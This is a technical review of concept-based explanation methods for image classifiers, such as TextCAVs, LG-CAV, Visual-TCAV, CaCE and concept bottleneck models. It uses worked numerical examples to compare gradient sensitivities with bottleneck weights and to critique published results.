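| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 100% | 100% |

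For atelectasis, the number of related sentences fell from 28 to 2. The number about support devices rose from 13 of the top 50 to 44, and these sentences filled the top five places in the biased network. One was "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately", which refers to breathing and feeding tubes. The other four classes changed much less.

The network's AUROC for atelectasis was 0.68 on the ordinary test set but 0.81 on a test set with the same bias, which is consistent with it having learned the shortcut. A developer who had only the 0.68 figure would see a slightly worse classifier, while the ranked sentences suggest why it is worse.

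This is good evidence that TextCAVs can detect a strong bias, but the bias here was as strong as possible because every training patient with atelectasis had a device. A shortcut that works for 70% of patients would be harder to detect. The experiment also compares two networks, whereas a developer usually has only the suspect one. In the standard network, 13 of the top 50 sentences were already about devices, and it is hard to say whether that is unusual without knowing the share of such sentences among all 5,000. The relevance labels depend on human judgement, and Nicolson and colleagues describe no second labeller, but labelling errors could hardly explain a fall from 28 to 2.

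The maps could have contributed to the difference. Nicolson and colleagues trained h and g on MIMIC-CXR's training set but do not say whether the biased network's maps used the full set or the biased one. In the biased set, atelectasis never appears without a device, so a map trained on it would have little basis for separating the two. Training both networks' maps on the full set would rule out this explanation.

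Even the standard network's rankings contained odd sentences. One of the top five for "no finding" reported a fractured sternal wire. Nicolson and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was an imperfect h, the network's use of unexpected features or a noisy gradient.

A noisy gradient seems the least likely cause here. Gradient noise usually means that the gradient fluctuates between nearly identical images, but at the penultimate layer the gradient is constant. Any noise would have to be in the learned weights, which are part of what the method is supposed to measure. The remaining possible causes are the network and the map. To distinguish between them, an analyst could use MIMIC-CXR's labels to build a second vector for support devices from x-rays with and without them. If the class were highly sensitive to the text vector but not to the image vector, the map would be the likely cause.

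### Fitting each vector to CLIP's scores

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, avoid a general map from CLIP to the network by training a separate vector for each phrase. CLIP scores a pool of 1,000 probe images for the phrase, half of them the best matches it can find and half the worst. Training then adjusts the vector v to minimise the average over these images of

(cos(v, f(x)) − cos(t, e(x)))²

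so that the network's features, projected on v, reproduce CLIP's judgement of which images are striped. As with the concept layer of a label-free bottleneck, the result is a detection direction, which is not ideal for a gradient test.

The basic version did worse than vectors from example images, because cosine similarities in CLIP have a different mean and spread from those in the target network. Huang and colleagues correct for this by rescaling CLIP's scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the cosine similarities between the network's own image features. They improve the method further by averaging over several prompts and by giving more weight to probe images whose similarity to known examples of the concept varies little.

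They tested the vectors on 468 concepts from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, training each vector on only ten images with the concept and ten without. Concept accuracy is the share of held-out images that a vector correctly classifies as having the concept or not, so chance is 50%. Concept-to-class accuracy is the average cosine similarity, times 100, between a concept's vector and the gradient of a class with a similar name. These are the results for a ResNet-50.

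| Concept vector | Concept accuracy | Concept-to-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Example images (Kim and colleagues) | 71.34 | 7.20 |
| Linear map from CLIP (Moayeri and colleagues) | 72.40 | 8.73 |
| LG-CAV, basic version | 67.52 | 5.99 |
| LG-CAV with rescaling | 74.19 | 16.92 |
| LG-CAV with all three additions | 76.48 | 26.05 |

The LG-CAV vectors in this table are defined by example images as well as text. Because the ten positive and ten negative images were available, Huang and colleagues added Kim's classification loss to their own. The third improvement also needs the positive images. The results show that CLIP's scores help when example images are scarce.

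For a different set of concepts, they trained vectors from text and unlabelled probe images alone. They then used CLIP to pick the 50 test images that best matched each phrase. On a ResNet-50, an average of 77% of these were among the vector's top 100 images, compared with 5% for random vectors. Because both the training scores and the test answers came from CLIP, this measures how well the vectors reproduce CLIP's judgements, including its mistakes.

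Concept-to-class accuracy is a questionable measure of a vector's quality. A vector scores high when it points along the gradient of a class whose name resembles the concept's. But a network may ignore a concept that people associate with a class, and an accurate vector for that concept should then score low. Finding such cases is one of the main reasons to test which concepts a network responds to.

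The vectors did much worse at an earlier layer. In a ResNet-18, concept accuracy fell from 77.45% to 70.99%, and concept-to-class accuracy fell from 24.58 to 1.40. Part of the drop in concept-to-class accuracy is expected, because cosines between vectors tend to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Huang and colleagues conclude that the vectors' lower quality and the heavy computation needed to train them limit the use of earlier layers.

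*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies the idea to models that give text answers to questions about images. A vision-language model scores a set of images for each concept, and linear regression predicts these scores from the multimodal model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The concept vector is the vector of regression weights, scaled to length 1. The method differentiates the average log-probability that the multimodal model gives to the tokens of an answer such as "malignant", rather than a class logit.

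### Changing the features until the prediction changes

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) presents CounTEX, a method that builds such explanations from text. CounTEX maps an image's features into CLIP's space and adds a weighted mixture of text-defined concept directions, adjusting the weights until the classifier predicts a chosen class. These weights are the explanation. If the prediction changes from horse to zebra, for example, a good explanation would give "striped" a large weight. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) uses a similar procedure for chest x-rays.

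A counterfactual differs from a concept sensitivity in that it starts from one image, covers all the concepts together and takes a step large enough to change the outcome. It also specifies the alternative class, so it suits questions such as why the network predicted "horse" rather than "zebra". However, the result depends on the map between the two spaces at every step of the search, and a mixture of concept directions may lead to features that no photograph would produce.

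The explanations can also be less specific to the image than they appear. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compared CounTEX with its own method, DeX, on two datasets for classifying photographs as private or public. CounTEX gave identical or very similar explanations for a large portion of the images. It also changed many concepts in each image at once, which left the result further from the original.

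This comparison comes from a competing method, but simple algebra makes the repetition plausible. If the maps and the class head are linear, adding one unit of a concept changes the difference between the "private" and "public" logits by the same amount for every image. The smallest change in concepts that switches the class then uses the same concepts every time, in larger or smaller amounts. In this case, a counterfactual contains little more than the sensitivities of the two classes and the image's distance from the boundary.

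### Saturation and attributions for a single image

A gradient can also be zero for a concept that matters, because of saturation. Suppose a unit in the network responds to stripes but never outputs more than 1, and a zebra photograph contains three times as many stripes as it takes to reach that limit. Adding or removing a few stripes doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, even though removing all of them would lower the output from 1 to 0.

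Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the input's total change of 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, apply this to concepts. Their baseline sets all activations of the chosen layer to zero. The attribution of each activation F_i to class k is

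(F_i − F_i⁰) × the average of ∂z_k/∂F_i along the straight path from F⁰ to F

where F⁰ is the baseline. These attributions add up to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's. De Santis and colleagues keep the positive ones, rescale them, and weight each by how strongly its channel responds to the concept. They also build a map of where in the picture the network detects the concept, and give less weight to activations elsewhere. The sum is the concept's attribution for that image and class.

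An ImageNet network classified a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. TextCAVs could show that the dalmatian class is sensitive to spots, but not that spots were responsible for the classification of this photograph. Visual-TCAV can show the latter even with a linear head, because each feature's attribution is then its weight times its value, which depends on the image.

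To compare the method with TCAV, De Santis and colleagues put coloured letter tags on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They trained five networks with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, then tested them on 200 wrongly tagged images per class. Lower accuracy on these images meant a network relied more on the tag. For cucumbers, the attributions of the tag and of the cucumber closely followed the accuracy. TCAV scores were high for both concepts in every network trained with tags, because TCAV counts only the signs of their effects and so cannot show which effect is larger.

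The network trained entirely on tagged images classified any picture without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". The attribution of the "Z" tag was correctly close to zero. But an explanation made only of positive contributions cannot directly show that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags.

Visual-TCAV still needs example images, about 30 per concept in many of these tests. De Santis and colleagues suggest text-defined vectors as future work and warn that attributions of related concepts, such as "car" and "wheel", overlap and do not add up to the prediction. The method therefore does not show whether the list of concepts is complete.

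*Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) addresses incomplete concept lists by starting with the network instead of a list. An algorithm finds important directions in the network. The method then collects the images or image patches that best match each direction and uses CLIP to find words for them. In a test with one vector for each CIFAR-10 class, the words fitted nine of the ten classes, but the method described the frog vector as "mating". With handwritten digits, it described the vector for "one" as "makefile". A user could take the words as suggestions and test them as text-defined concepts.

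### How far to trust a gradient

With a linear head, a step of any size ε along the concept vector v changes the logit by exactly εS, and saturation cannot occur between the features and the logit. The oldest complaint about gradients, that they describe only extremely small changes, therefore does not apply to the logit. But people want to know what would happen if the zebra had no stripes, and the earlier layers may still saturate. Removing the stripes from the photograph could therefore move the features by a different amount or in a different direction than the concept vector suggests.

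An analyst can check a gradient at an earlier layer by making a large change to the image's representation there and running the rest of the network. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) does this for a photograph that a network had classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing a concept from parts of the representation left the predicted class unchanged in both trials. Adding another concept afterwards changed it to an apartment building with 22% confidence in one trial and to a runway with 57% confidence in the other. The method learns its concept directions from the network, but the same check would work with text-defined vectors.

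A concept's TCAV score can depend on the layer at which it is measured. *Explaining Explainability* reports ImageNet classes, among them "dock" and "lionfish", for which at least one concept has inconsistent TCAV scores across layers. This inconsistency is not necessarily an error, since a network can use a texture in early layers and combine it with other information in later ones. A claim such as "the network is sensitive to stripes" is therefore incomplete without the layer. TextCAVs avoids inconsistent scores by always using the penultimate layer, but this also means it cannot show whether the network's sensitivity to a concept differs between layers.

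Concept vectors from example images are also unstable. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the same concept images from 30 different sets of random images. In the seven networks they could test this way, the average cosine similarity between two vectors for the same concept ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Using the difference between the average activations for concept and random images instead raised it to between 0.60 and 0.83. De Santis and colleagues use differences of averages for this reason, as does *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept-based saliency maps.

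A text-defined vector needs no random images, so the same phrase and the same h always give the same vector. The vector could still change if h were retrained from a different starting point, or if "striped" were replaced with "stripes" or "a striped animal". The counterpart to Kim's repeated runs would be to train h several times, try several wordings, and keep only the findings that recur across them. Sensitivities to a large set of unrelated phrases would provide the control that random images provide for TCAV. At the penultimate layer, each additional phrase requires one pass through the text encoder, so retraining h would take most of the computation.

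## Why a bottleneck weight and a gradient can disagree

An invented example shows how the two numbers can differ. Suppose a network has only two features, one that responds to fur and one that responds to snow, and its head for the class "husky" has the weights w = (1, 2). The concept vectors, both of length 1, are fur = (1, 0) and snow = (0, 1). The husky logit is w · f plus a constant, so it rises by 1 for each unit of fur and by 2 for each unit of snow. The network probably learned from photographs in which most huskies stood in snow.

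### Presence and use

A photograph of a husky on grass has the features f = (3, 0). Its snow score is 0, so snow contributes nothing to the logit of 3. The sensitivity to snow, the dot product of w and the snow vector, is still 2 because it depends only on the head. The score measures how much of the concept the features contain, while the sensitivity measures how the logit would respond to more of it. For a photograph of a cat in deep snow, the snow score is high, but a "cat" head with weights (1, 0) has a sensitivity to snow of 0.

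For a husky in snow with f = (3, 2), fur contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to the logit and snow contributes 2 × 2 = 4. These figures depend on where zero is set for each score. If the network fails to recognize the husky on grass, the lack of snow is a good explanation, but snow contributes 0 to that logit because its score is 0. Measured against a typical training photograph with a snow score of 2, snow would contribute 2 × (0 − 2) = −4.

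When a concept suits the class, people can easily assume that the model uses it just because it is active. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, imagine a bird classifier in which "has red plumage" is active for every cardinal, although the crest determines the prediction. Nobody would question an explanation based on plumage, because cardinals are red.

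### Two heads on the same features

An analyst may train a bottleneck's head on different photographs from those used to train the original head. Suppose the bottleneck's head uses the same two features, but half of the huskies and half of the other dogs in its training photographs stand in snow. Snow then doesn't help distinguish huskies from other dogs, so the sparsity penalty sets its weight to zero, leaving the weights (1, 0).

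Suppose the original network classifies an image as "husky" when its logit exceeds 4, and the bottleneck does so when its logit exceeds 2. The original network gives the husky on grass a logit of 3 and misses it. It gives a short-haired dog in snow, with f = (1, 2), a logit of 5 and misclassifies it as a husky. The bottleneck gives the two images logits of 3 and 1 and classifies both correctly.

An analyst who assumed that the bottleneck's zero weight on snow described the original network would miss the fault that caused both errors. The gradient reveals this fault because it uses the original w. A bottleneck built to reproduce w would reveal it too.

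### A missing concept

If "snow" is removed from the concept bank, the gradient method still gives a sensitivity of 1 to fur, which is correct. But the analyst can't tell from that number that the network responds twice as strongly to snow. The analyst has to think of snow, and can then test it with one more dot product.

Because the bottleneck can use only the fur score, its weight on fur may change to make up for the missing concept. Suppose the snow feature rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of fur in the training photographs. A fur-only head fitted to the original logits would give fur a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and a head fitted to class labels could shift in the same way. Part of the weight labelled "fur" would then be due to snow.

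This also affects interventions. If a user corrects a fur score from 3 to 1, the bottleneck's logit falls by 4, while the same change in the original network's first feature lowers that network's logit by only 2. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) adds that it is unclear whether users can correct scores as intended when the set of concepts is incomplete.

A drop in accuracy may indicate that a concept is missing, but not which one. Accuracy may not drop at all, since leaving out a misleading concept can improve a classifier. With the fur weight fixed at 2, the residual predictor of Yuksekgonul and colleagues could restore the original logit by learning the weights (−1, 2). The explanation would still show a fur weight of 2, beside an unnamed residual.

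### Overlapping concepts

So far the concept vectors have been at right angles, which vectors made from text rarely are. Keep the same features and head, but let snow = (0.6, 0.8). This vector still has length 1, but it now points partly towards fur, perhaps because many photographs of snow show furry animals. The sensitivities are

S_fur = (1, 2) · (1, 0) = 1

S_snow = (1, 2) · (0.6, 0.8) = 2.2

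To write the same head as a bottleneck, we need weights β that turn the two concept scores into the old logit. The fur score is f₁ and the snow score is 0.6 f₁ + 0.8 f₂, so the weights must satisfy

β_fur f₁ + β_snow (0.6 f₁ + 0.8 f₂) = f₁ + 2 f₂

Matching the f₂ terms gives β_snow = 2.5. Matching the f₁ terms then gives β_fur = 1 − 0.6 × 2.5 = −0.5. Fur has a positive sensitivity and a negative weight, although the bottleneck and the original head compute the same logit for every image.

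The general rule takes two lines. A bottleneck that reproduces the head must build w out of the concept vectors, so w = Σ_j β_j c_j. The sensitivity to concept i is the dot product of c_i with this sum:

S_i = c_i · w = Σ_j (c_i · c_j) β_j

If G is the table of dot products between the concept vectors, then S = Gβ. In the example, G has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so S_fur = −0.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1 and S_snow = 0.6 × (−0.5) + 2.5 = 2.2. When the unit vectors are all at right angles to each other, G is the identity matrix and the two methods give the same numbers.

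They differ otherwise because they describe different steps through the feature space.

| Change in features | Fur score | Snow score | Husky logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the fur vector | +1 | +0.6 | +1 |
| (1, −0.75) | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8), along the snow vector | +0.6 | +1 | +2.2 |
| (0, 1.25) | 0 | +1 | +2.5 |

A sensitivity measures how the class score changes when the features move along one concept vector and the other concept scores are free to change, while a bottleneck weight measures the change when one concept score rises and the others stay fixed. To raise the fur score without raising the snow score, the features must lose some of the second feature, which lowers the "husky" score by more than the added fur raises it. The weight of −0.5 therefore corrects for the fur already included in the snow score, and doesn't mean that fur is evidence against "husky".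 The step (1, −0.75) may also lead to features that no photograph would produce.

For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, solving the rule for the first weight gives

β₁ = (S₁ − ρ S₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If both sensitivities are positive, the first concept's weight is negative whenever its sensitivity is less than ρ times the other. In this example, the sensitivities are 1 and 2.2 and ρ is 0.6, so the weight is negative because 1 is less than 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32. Ozdemir and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.692 between the text vectors in one large concept bank. At that cosine, the weaker of two concepts would get a negative weight if its sensitivity were less than about 69% of the stronger one's. A real bank has many interacting concepts, so this two-concept threshold is not exact, but sign reversals should be common.

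### When the overlap misleads the gradient

*Explaining Explainability* describes an experiment with the opposite problem, where a concept's high sensitivity probably overstates how much the network relies on it. The images contained simple shapes, and the class was "striped triangles". When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely in training, only the concepts "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In a second dataset, only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high score too, and its vector had begun to overlap with the vector for "triangle".

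The rule accounts for this, because a network that gives red a weight of 0 and triangle a positive weight still has a sensitivity to red of ρ times the triangle weight. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the paper concludes that it probably did not use red. This is reasonable, although perfect accuracy does not rule out a small effect of red on the logit.

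Vectors can also overlap negatively. Each shape had only one colour, and the vector for red pointed partly away from those for blue and green. A step towards red is then also a step away from blue, so the sensitivity to red includes the effects of both changes.

Bottleneck weights would handle these cases better if the bank contained every relevant concept and the vectors were accurate. But small changes in the vectors affect the weights much more than the sensitivities. Suppose another wording of "snow" gives the vector (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity to snow changes only from 2.2 to 2.0, while the weight of fur changes from −0.5 to −1.67 and the weight of snow from 2.5 to 3.33. The more two vectors overlap, the more the weights magnify small differences between them.

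*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) compares the two calculations directly. Its method extends concept sensitivities to concepts that a single direction can't represent, and it can treat concepts individually or jointly. With linear concepts and unit vectors, the individual version gives S and the joint version gives β. In the paper's example, the output is y = x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Both concepts get values of about 1 when treated individually, but −9 and 10 when treated jointly, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁ is the only way to write the output in terms of the two concepts.

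They then tested both versions on the bird photographs with 112 attributes. For each image, they ranked the attributes by importance and counted how many of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. The top 30 included 98.2% of the labelled attributes for the individual version and 31.5% for the joint version. A random ranking would include about 27% (30/112).

Bai and colleagues conclude that the individual version agrees better with human perception, and they use it in practice. However, their test treats an attribute as important if the bird has it, whether or not the network uses it. If a network recognised cardinals only by their crests, an explanation that ranked the crest first and every other attribute last would be correct but score badly. The near-random result for the joint version is a good reason to distrust joint weights over 112 overlapping concepts, but it doesn't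 show that the individual version correctly identifies what the network uses.

### Banks with too few or too many concepts

The rule S = Gβ assumes that w is a linear combination of the concept vectors. If it isn't, w has a component orthogonal to all of them, which doesn't affect any concept's sensitivity. The rule still holds if β gives the combination closest to w, but the resulting bottleneck no longer computes the original logit.

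If the bank contains only "fur", for example, the closest combination gives it a weight of 1 and leaves out the part (0, 2). Adding the overlapping snow vector changes the weight of fur from 1 to −0.5, while the sensitivity to fur stays at 1. A concept's bottleneck weight therefore depends on which other concepts are in the bank, so comparing weights between two banks can be misleading even when the network is the same.

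An analyst who has w can calculate the share of its squared length that lies within the span. Fur alone covers 20%, and the overlapping snow vector alone covers 97%. Even 97% does not guarantee similar predictions, because the missing 3% may lie in a direction along which the images vary a lot. The text banks of Yuksekgonul and colleagues held at most 822 concepts, for image vectors with 1,024 entries, so none could span the whole space.

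In a related result, Bai and colleagues prove that when there are fewer concepts than features, many different changes in the features produce the same change in the concept scores. They compare this to changing an object's colour alone or together with its shape. With only "fur" in the bank, the steps (1, 0) and (1, 1) both raise the fur score by 1, but the first raises the husky logit by 1 and the second by 3. The method uses the smallest step that produces a given change in the scores, which is a sensible convention, but the network does not determine this choice.

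When there are more concepts than features, the weights are no longer unique. If we add "ice" = (0, 1) to the bank with fur and the overlapping snow vector, every set of weights in this table produces exactly the same husky logit.

| Way of choosing the weights | Fur | Snow | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on ice | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| No weight on snow | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
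| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.34 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

The sensitivities are 1 for fur, 2.2 for snow and 2 for ice in every case, but the weight of fur can be negative, zero or positive, depending on a rule unrelated to how the network responds to fur. Most sparse bottlenecks penalise absolute weights, which favours the third row, where fur is omitted. A real head also has to fit labelled images, so the penalty usually changes the function a little.

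This problem arises in practice with large text banks. The label-free ImageNet bottleneck maps 2,048 features to 4,505 concepts, so at least 2,457 independent changes to a class's weights would leave its logit the same for every image. The penalty selects one sparse solution. If a concept is missing from that solution, this is weak evidence that the class doesn't depend on it, since the weights on other concepts may include its contribution.

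### The effect of changing the photograph

People often want to know something else, namely what the network would have predicted if the photograph had shown no snow. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define this effect for a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0):

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is the average over images. The term do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image while leaving every other concept unchanged. Selecting images that already contain the concept is different, because those images may also vary in other ways. Huskies photographed in snow, for instance, may have thicker coats than those photographed in summer.

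Suppose that adding snow under the husky on grass also hides its legs, so the features change from (3, 0) to (2.5, 2). The logit rises by 3.5, from 3 to 6.5. With the overlapping vectors, the sensitivity to snow was 2.2 and the bottleneck weight was 2.5. Neither figure measures how many units of snow a snowy scene adds, or what else the snow changes in the features.

Goyal and colleagues measured how far TCAV can differ from a concept's true effect on a prediction. In one test, the classes were horizontal and vertical bars, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. In both, they could change the concept directly and record the change in the predicted probability. The third test classified celebrity portraits as men or women, with blond hair as the concept. To change the hair colour, they used an image generator called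 StarGAN. The second column of the table gives the share of training images with the concept in each class.

| Concept | Share in the two classes | Effect of changing it | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.049 (estimated) | 0.755 |
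| Blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.523 (estimated) | 1.00 |

TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a score of 0.76 does not mean the effect is large. Still, the bar network in the first row ignored colour completely, so its score should have been near 0.5.

TCAV's gradient correctly predicts what the network would do if its features moved slightly along the concept vector. Correlation enters through the vector, which may combine colour with whatever tends to accompany it. Goyal and colleagues call TCAV correlation-based, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations* describes it as capturing association, but these descriptions fit only the vector, not the gradient. A bottleneck weight is likewise the true effect of overwriting one score inside the bottleneck, which may differ from the effect of changing the photograph.

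Under strong assumptions, one of the two numbers matches the effect on the logit. Suppose each concept always moves the features along a fixed direction, in proportion to its amount. If the concept vectors are these directions, a sensitivity gives the effect of one unit of the concept. If the vectors are perfect detectors, each measuring one concept and ignoring the others, the bottleneck weights give the effect. With the overlapping vectors, the effect of a unit of fur would be 1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Pahde and colleagues call such directions patterns and such detectors filters, but text-defined vectors may be neither.

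Pairs of images can show how a particular concept affects the logit. Pahde and colleagues changed the brightness of hand x-rays and compared each image's features before and after. The dot product of w with the change in features is the effect on the logit, regardless of the concept vector's direction. This requires a way to change the concept in an image, which is easy for brightness but much harder for a bone spur.

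Generative models can produce the missing images, but they may have learned the same correlations. Goyal and colleagues trained one to generate pairs of images that differed only in the concept. For the bars, it estimated effects of 0.02 and 0.59, close to the true values of 0.00 and 0.58. A second version, which altered existing images, estimated 0.00 and 0.30. Goyal and colleagues warn that such a model might add cars whenever someone asks for bicycles, and they recommend checking that it finds no effect for a concept that should have none.

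Changing one concept while holding the others fixed may not make sense. A shape can't become red and stay blue, and a change of season brings both snow and thicker coats. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and a mapping from concepts to images. It then calculates, for example, the probability that adding snow would change the prediction to "husky", among images that have no snow and that the network does not already classify as huskies. This probability depends on the assumed causal model, so the analyst has to justify that model too.

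Rountree and colleagues instead build causal criteria into the training of a new model. Their network converts a frozen network's features into one vector per concept and predicts from those vectors alone. Training penalises the model if switching on an absent concept changes the output, or if the separate contributions of the present concepts do not add up to the correct answer. The method needs concept labels, and the new model replaces the original head. They state that they measure the effects of concepts on outputs within this model and make no claims about its inputs. In the husky example, such an effect would be the change in output when the snow vector is removed from the new model but the snow is still in the photograph.

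## Bottlenecks that copy the original network

A concept bottleneck can explain an existing network if it reproduces what that network does. The most direct way to build one is to write each class's original weight vector as a combination of concept vectors. Stammer and colleagues describe OpenCBM, the method of Tan et al., as doing this by repeatedly picking the concept closest to the part of the trained classifier still unexplained. The approach requires concept vectors in the network's own space, and a large bank of concepts allows many different combinations. Some newer methods instead tie the bottleneck to the network's predictions or to patterns in its features.

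### Linking a classifier to words without CLIP

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to using CLIP to explain another network. If CLIP supplies the concept scores, the explanation depends on CLIP's notion of similarity and can inherit its faults, such as its sensitivity to text written on an object. In the version accepted for the Findings track of CVPR, a computer vision conference, they add that reading a classifier through Moayeri's alignment map in practice amounts to interpreting CLIP. This overstates the problem, since the mapped features can't contain anything the classifier's own features lacked, but the scores do depend on how CLIP arranges its space.

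Their method, U-F²-CBM, replaces CLIP's text encoder with MiniLM, a small language model that turns a sentence into 384 numbers and learned only from text. MiniLM encodes "an image of a goldfish", and the same phrase for every other class, which gives a vector u_k for each class k. A photograph then goes through the frozen classifier, which produces features f and class probabilities o_k. A new three-layer network maps f to 384 numbers, scaled to length 1. If we call the result m, the new score for class k is s_k = m · u_k. Training changes only the new network, and minimises

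−Σ_k o_k log(e^{s_k} / Σ_j e^{s_j})

This is lowest when the new probabilities equal the classifier's own. The procedure uses ImageNet's training photographs but not their labels, although the classifier itself learned from those labels.

The published loss can't achieve that match for a confident classifier. The scores are cosines between −1 and 1, so a softmax over 1,000 of them gives no class more than about 0.7%. Matching a probability of 90% would require multiplying the cosines by a large constant, but neither the formula nor the pseudocode includes one. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, and training can still get that right.

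The bottleneck needs no further training. Its concept bank consists of the 20,000 most common English words, minus class names, their synonyms, broader categories and related species. For "tiger shark", this removes "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal". MiniLM encodes each remaining word as a vector c_j. An image's score for the word is m · c_j, and the word's weight for class k is c_j · u_k, the similarity between the two texts. The class logit is

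z_k = Σ_j (m · c_j)(c_j · u_k)

A user can swap in another list of words at any time, because a new word only has to pass through MiniLM.

### Does U-F²-CBM preserve the classifier's reasoning?

Sammani and colleagues claim that it does, for two reasons. The training targets are the original classifier's own probabilities, and the bottleneck changes the linear classifier only by rescaling it with a matrix computed from the concepts. But the linear classifier in the second argument is the set of class-name vectors u_k. The original head's weights w_k are used only to compute the target probabilities during training, and don't appear in the formula for z_k.

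The new model also replaces the original head, which computes a weighted sum of the features, with three layers that have nonlinear steps in between. Training it on the original's outputs doesn't guarantee that it computes them in the same way.

The concept scores are also less informative than they look. ImageNet has 1,000 class names, and their vectors almost certainly span MiniLM's 384-dimensional space. The class scores then determine m completely, and the score for any word c is a fixed weighted sum of them:

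m · c = Σ_k a_k s_k

The weights a_k depend only on the texts. Two photographs with the same class scores therefore get the same score for "orange", even if one shows an orange goldfish and the other a white one. The class scores may contain some visual detail, for instance if a red object slightly raises the scores of several classes that are often red. But a goldfish photograph's high score for "orange" could come mainly from what MiniLM learned about the word "goldfish".

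Some of the paper's failure cases fit this explanation. For the class "drake", a male duck, the bottleneck's concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because MiniLM associates the word with the musician Drake. For "African grey", a parrot, they included "Tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues reply that such words contribute only about 0.01% of the total logit. But the average contribution across the 20,000 words in the sum is about 0.005%, so correct words may contribute just as little. The weights have no sparsity penalty, and a user can inspect only a tiny part of each explanation.

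In a more promising example, one of the top concepts for a photograph of a dumbbell was "lift arm on the side". ImageNet's dumbbells usually appear with an arm lifting them, and the paper takes the phrase as a sign that the classifier learned this bias. But MiniLM would give the phrase the same weight for "dumbbell" even if the classifier had been trained only on dumbbells lying on the floor. Training one classifier on each kind of picture and comparing the explanations would show whether the phrase reflects what the classifier learned or how MiniLM associates the words.

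### Accuracy across 40 classifiers

Sammani and colleagues linked about 40 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, to text in this way and reported an average loss of about 0.2 percentage points. They give bottleneck accuracies for 26 of the classifiers. The table shows five of these accuracies, in per cent.

| Network | Original | After linking to text | Bottleneck |
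|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 75.80 | 73.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.07 | 80.70 | 79.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 84.22 | 84.40 | 82.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.11 | 84.95 | 83.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B (high resolution) | 87.50 | 87.34 | 86.4 |

Where the paper also gives the original network's accuracy, the bottleneck loses between one and three points, a small loss for a head trained without class labels. The method also works on other kinds of image. On satellite photographs, a ResNet-50 scored 93.95% and its bottleneck 94.22%. On scenes, the original network scored 54.77% and its bottleneck 51.57%.

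The paper also reports that its bottlenecks outperform supervised ones based on CLIP. With a ResNet-50, for example, U-F²-CBM reached 73.9% on ImageNet, against 72.9% for the best bottleneck on CLIP's version of that network. But the ResNet-50 under U-F²-CBM had already learned ImageNet's classes from more than a million labelled photographs, and the bottleneck gains that knowledge by copying its probabilities. The comparison therefore reflects the difference between the underlying networks as much as the difference between the two ways of building a bottleneck.

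### M-CBM: concepts from the network's own features

U-F²-CBM takes its concepts from a dictionary, so nothing guarantees that they correspond to what the network detects. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, start from the features instead. Their method, M-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on the features of the target network. With h for the activations of its learned patterns and f′ for the reconstruction of the features f, training minimises

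‖f − f′‖² + λ Σ_i h_i

where the second term is again a sparsity penalty. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, there are 8,192 patterns, and a photograph activates about 39 of them. De Santis and colleagues discard patterns that almost never occur, then give the reconstructions to the original head. It keeps 96.6% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 98.4% on a bird dataset. This is good evidence that the patterns contain most of what the original head needs.

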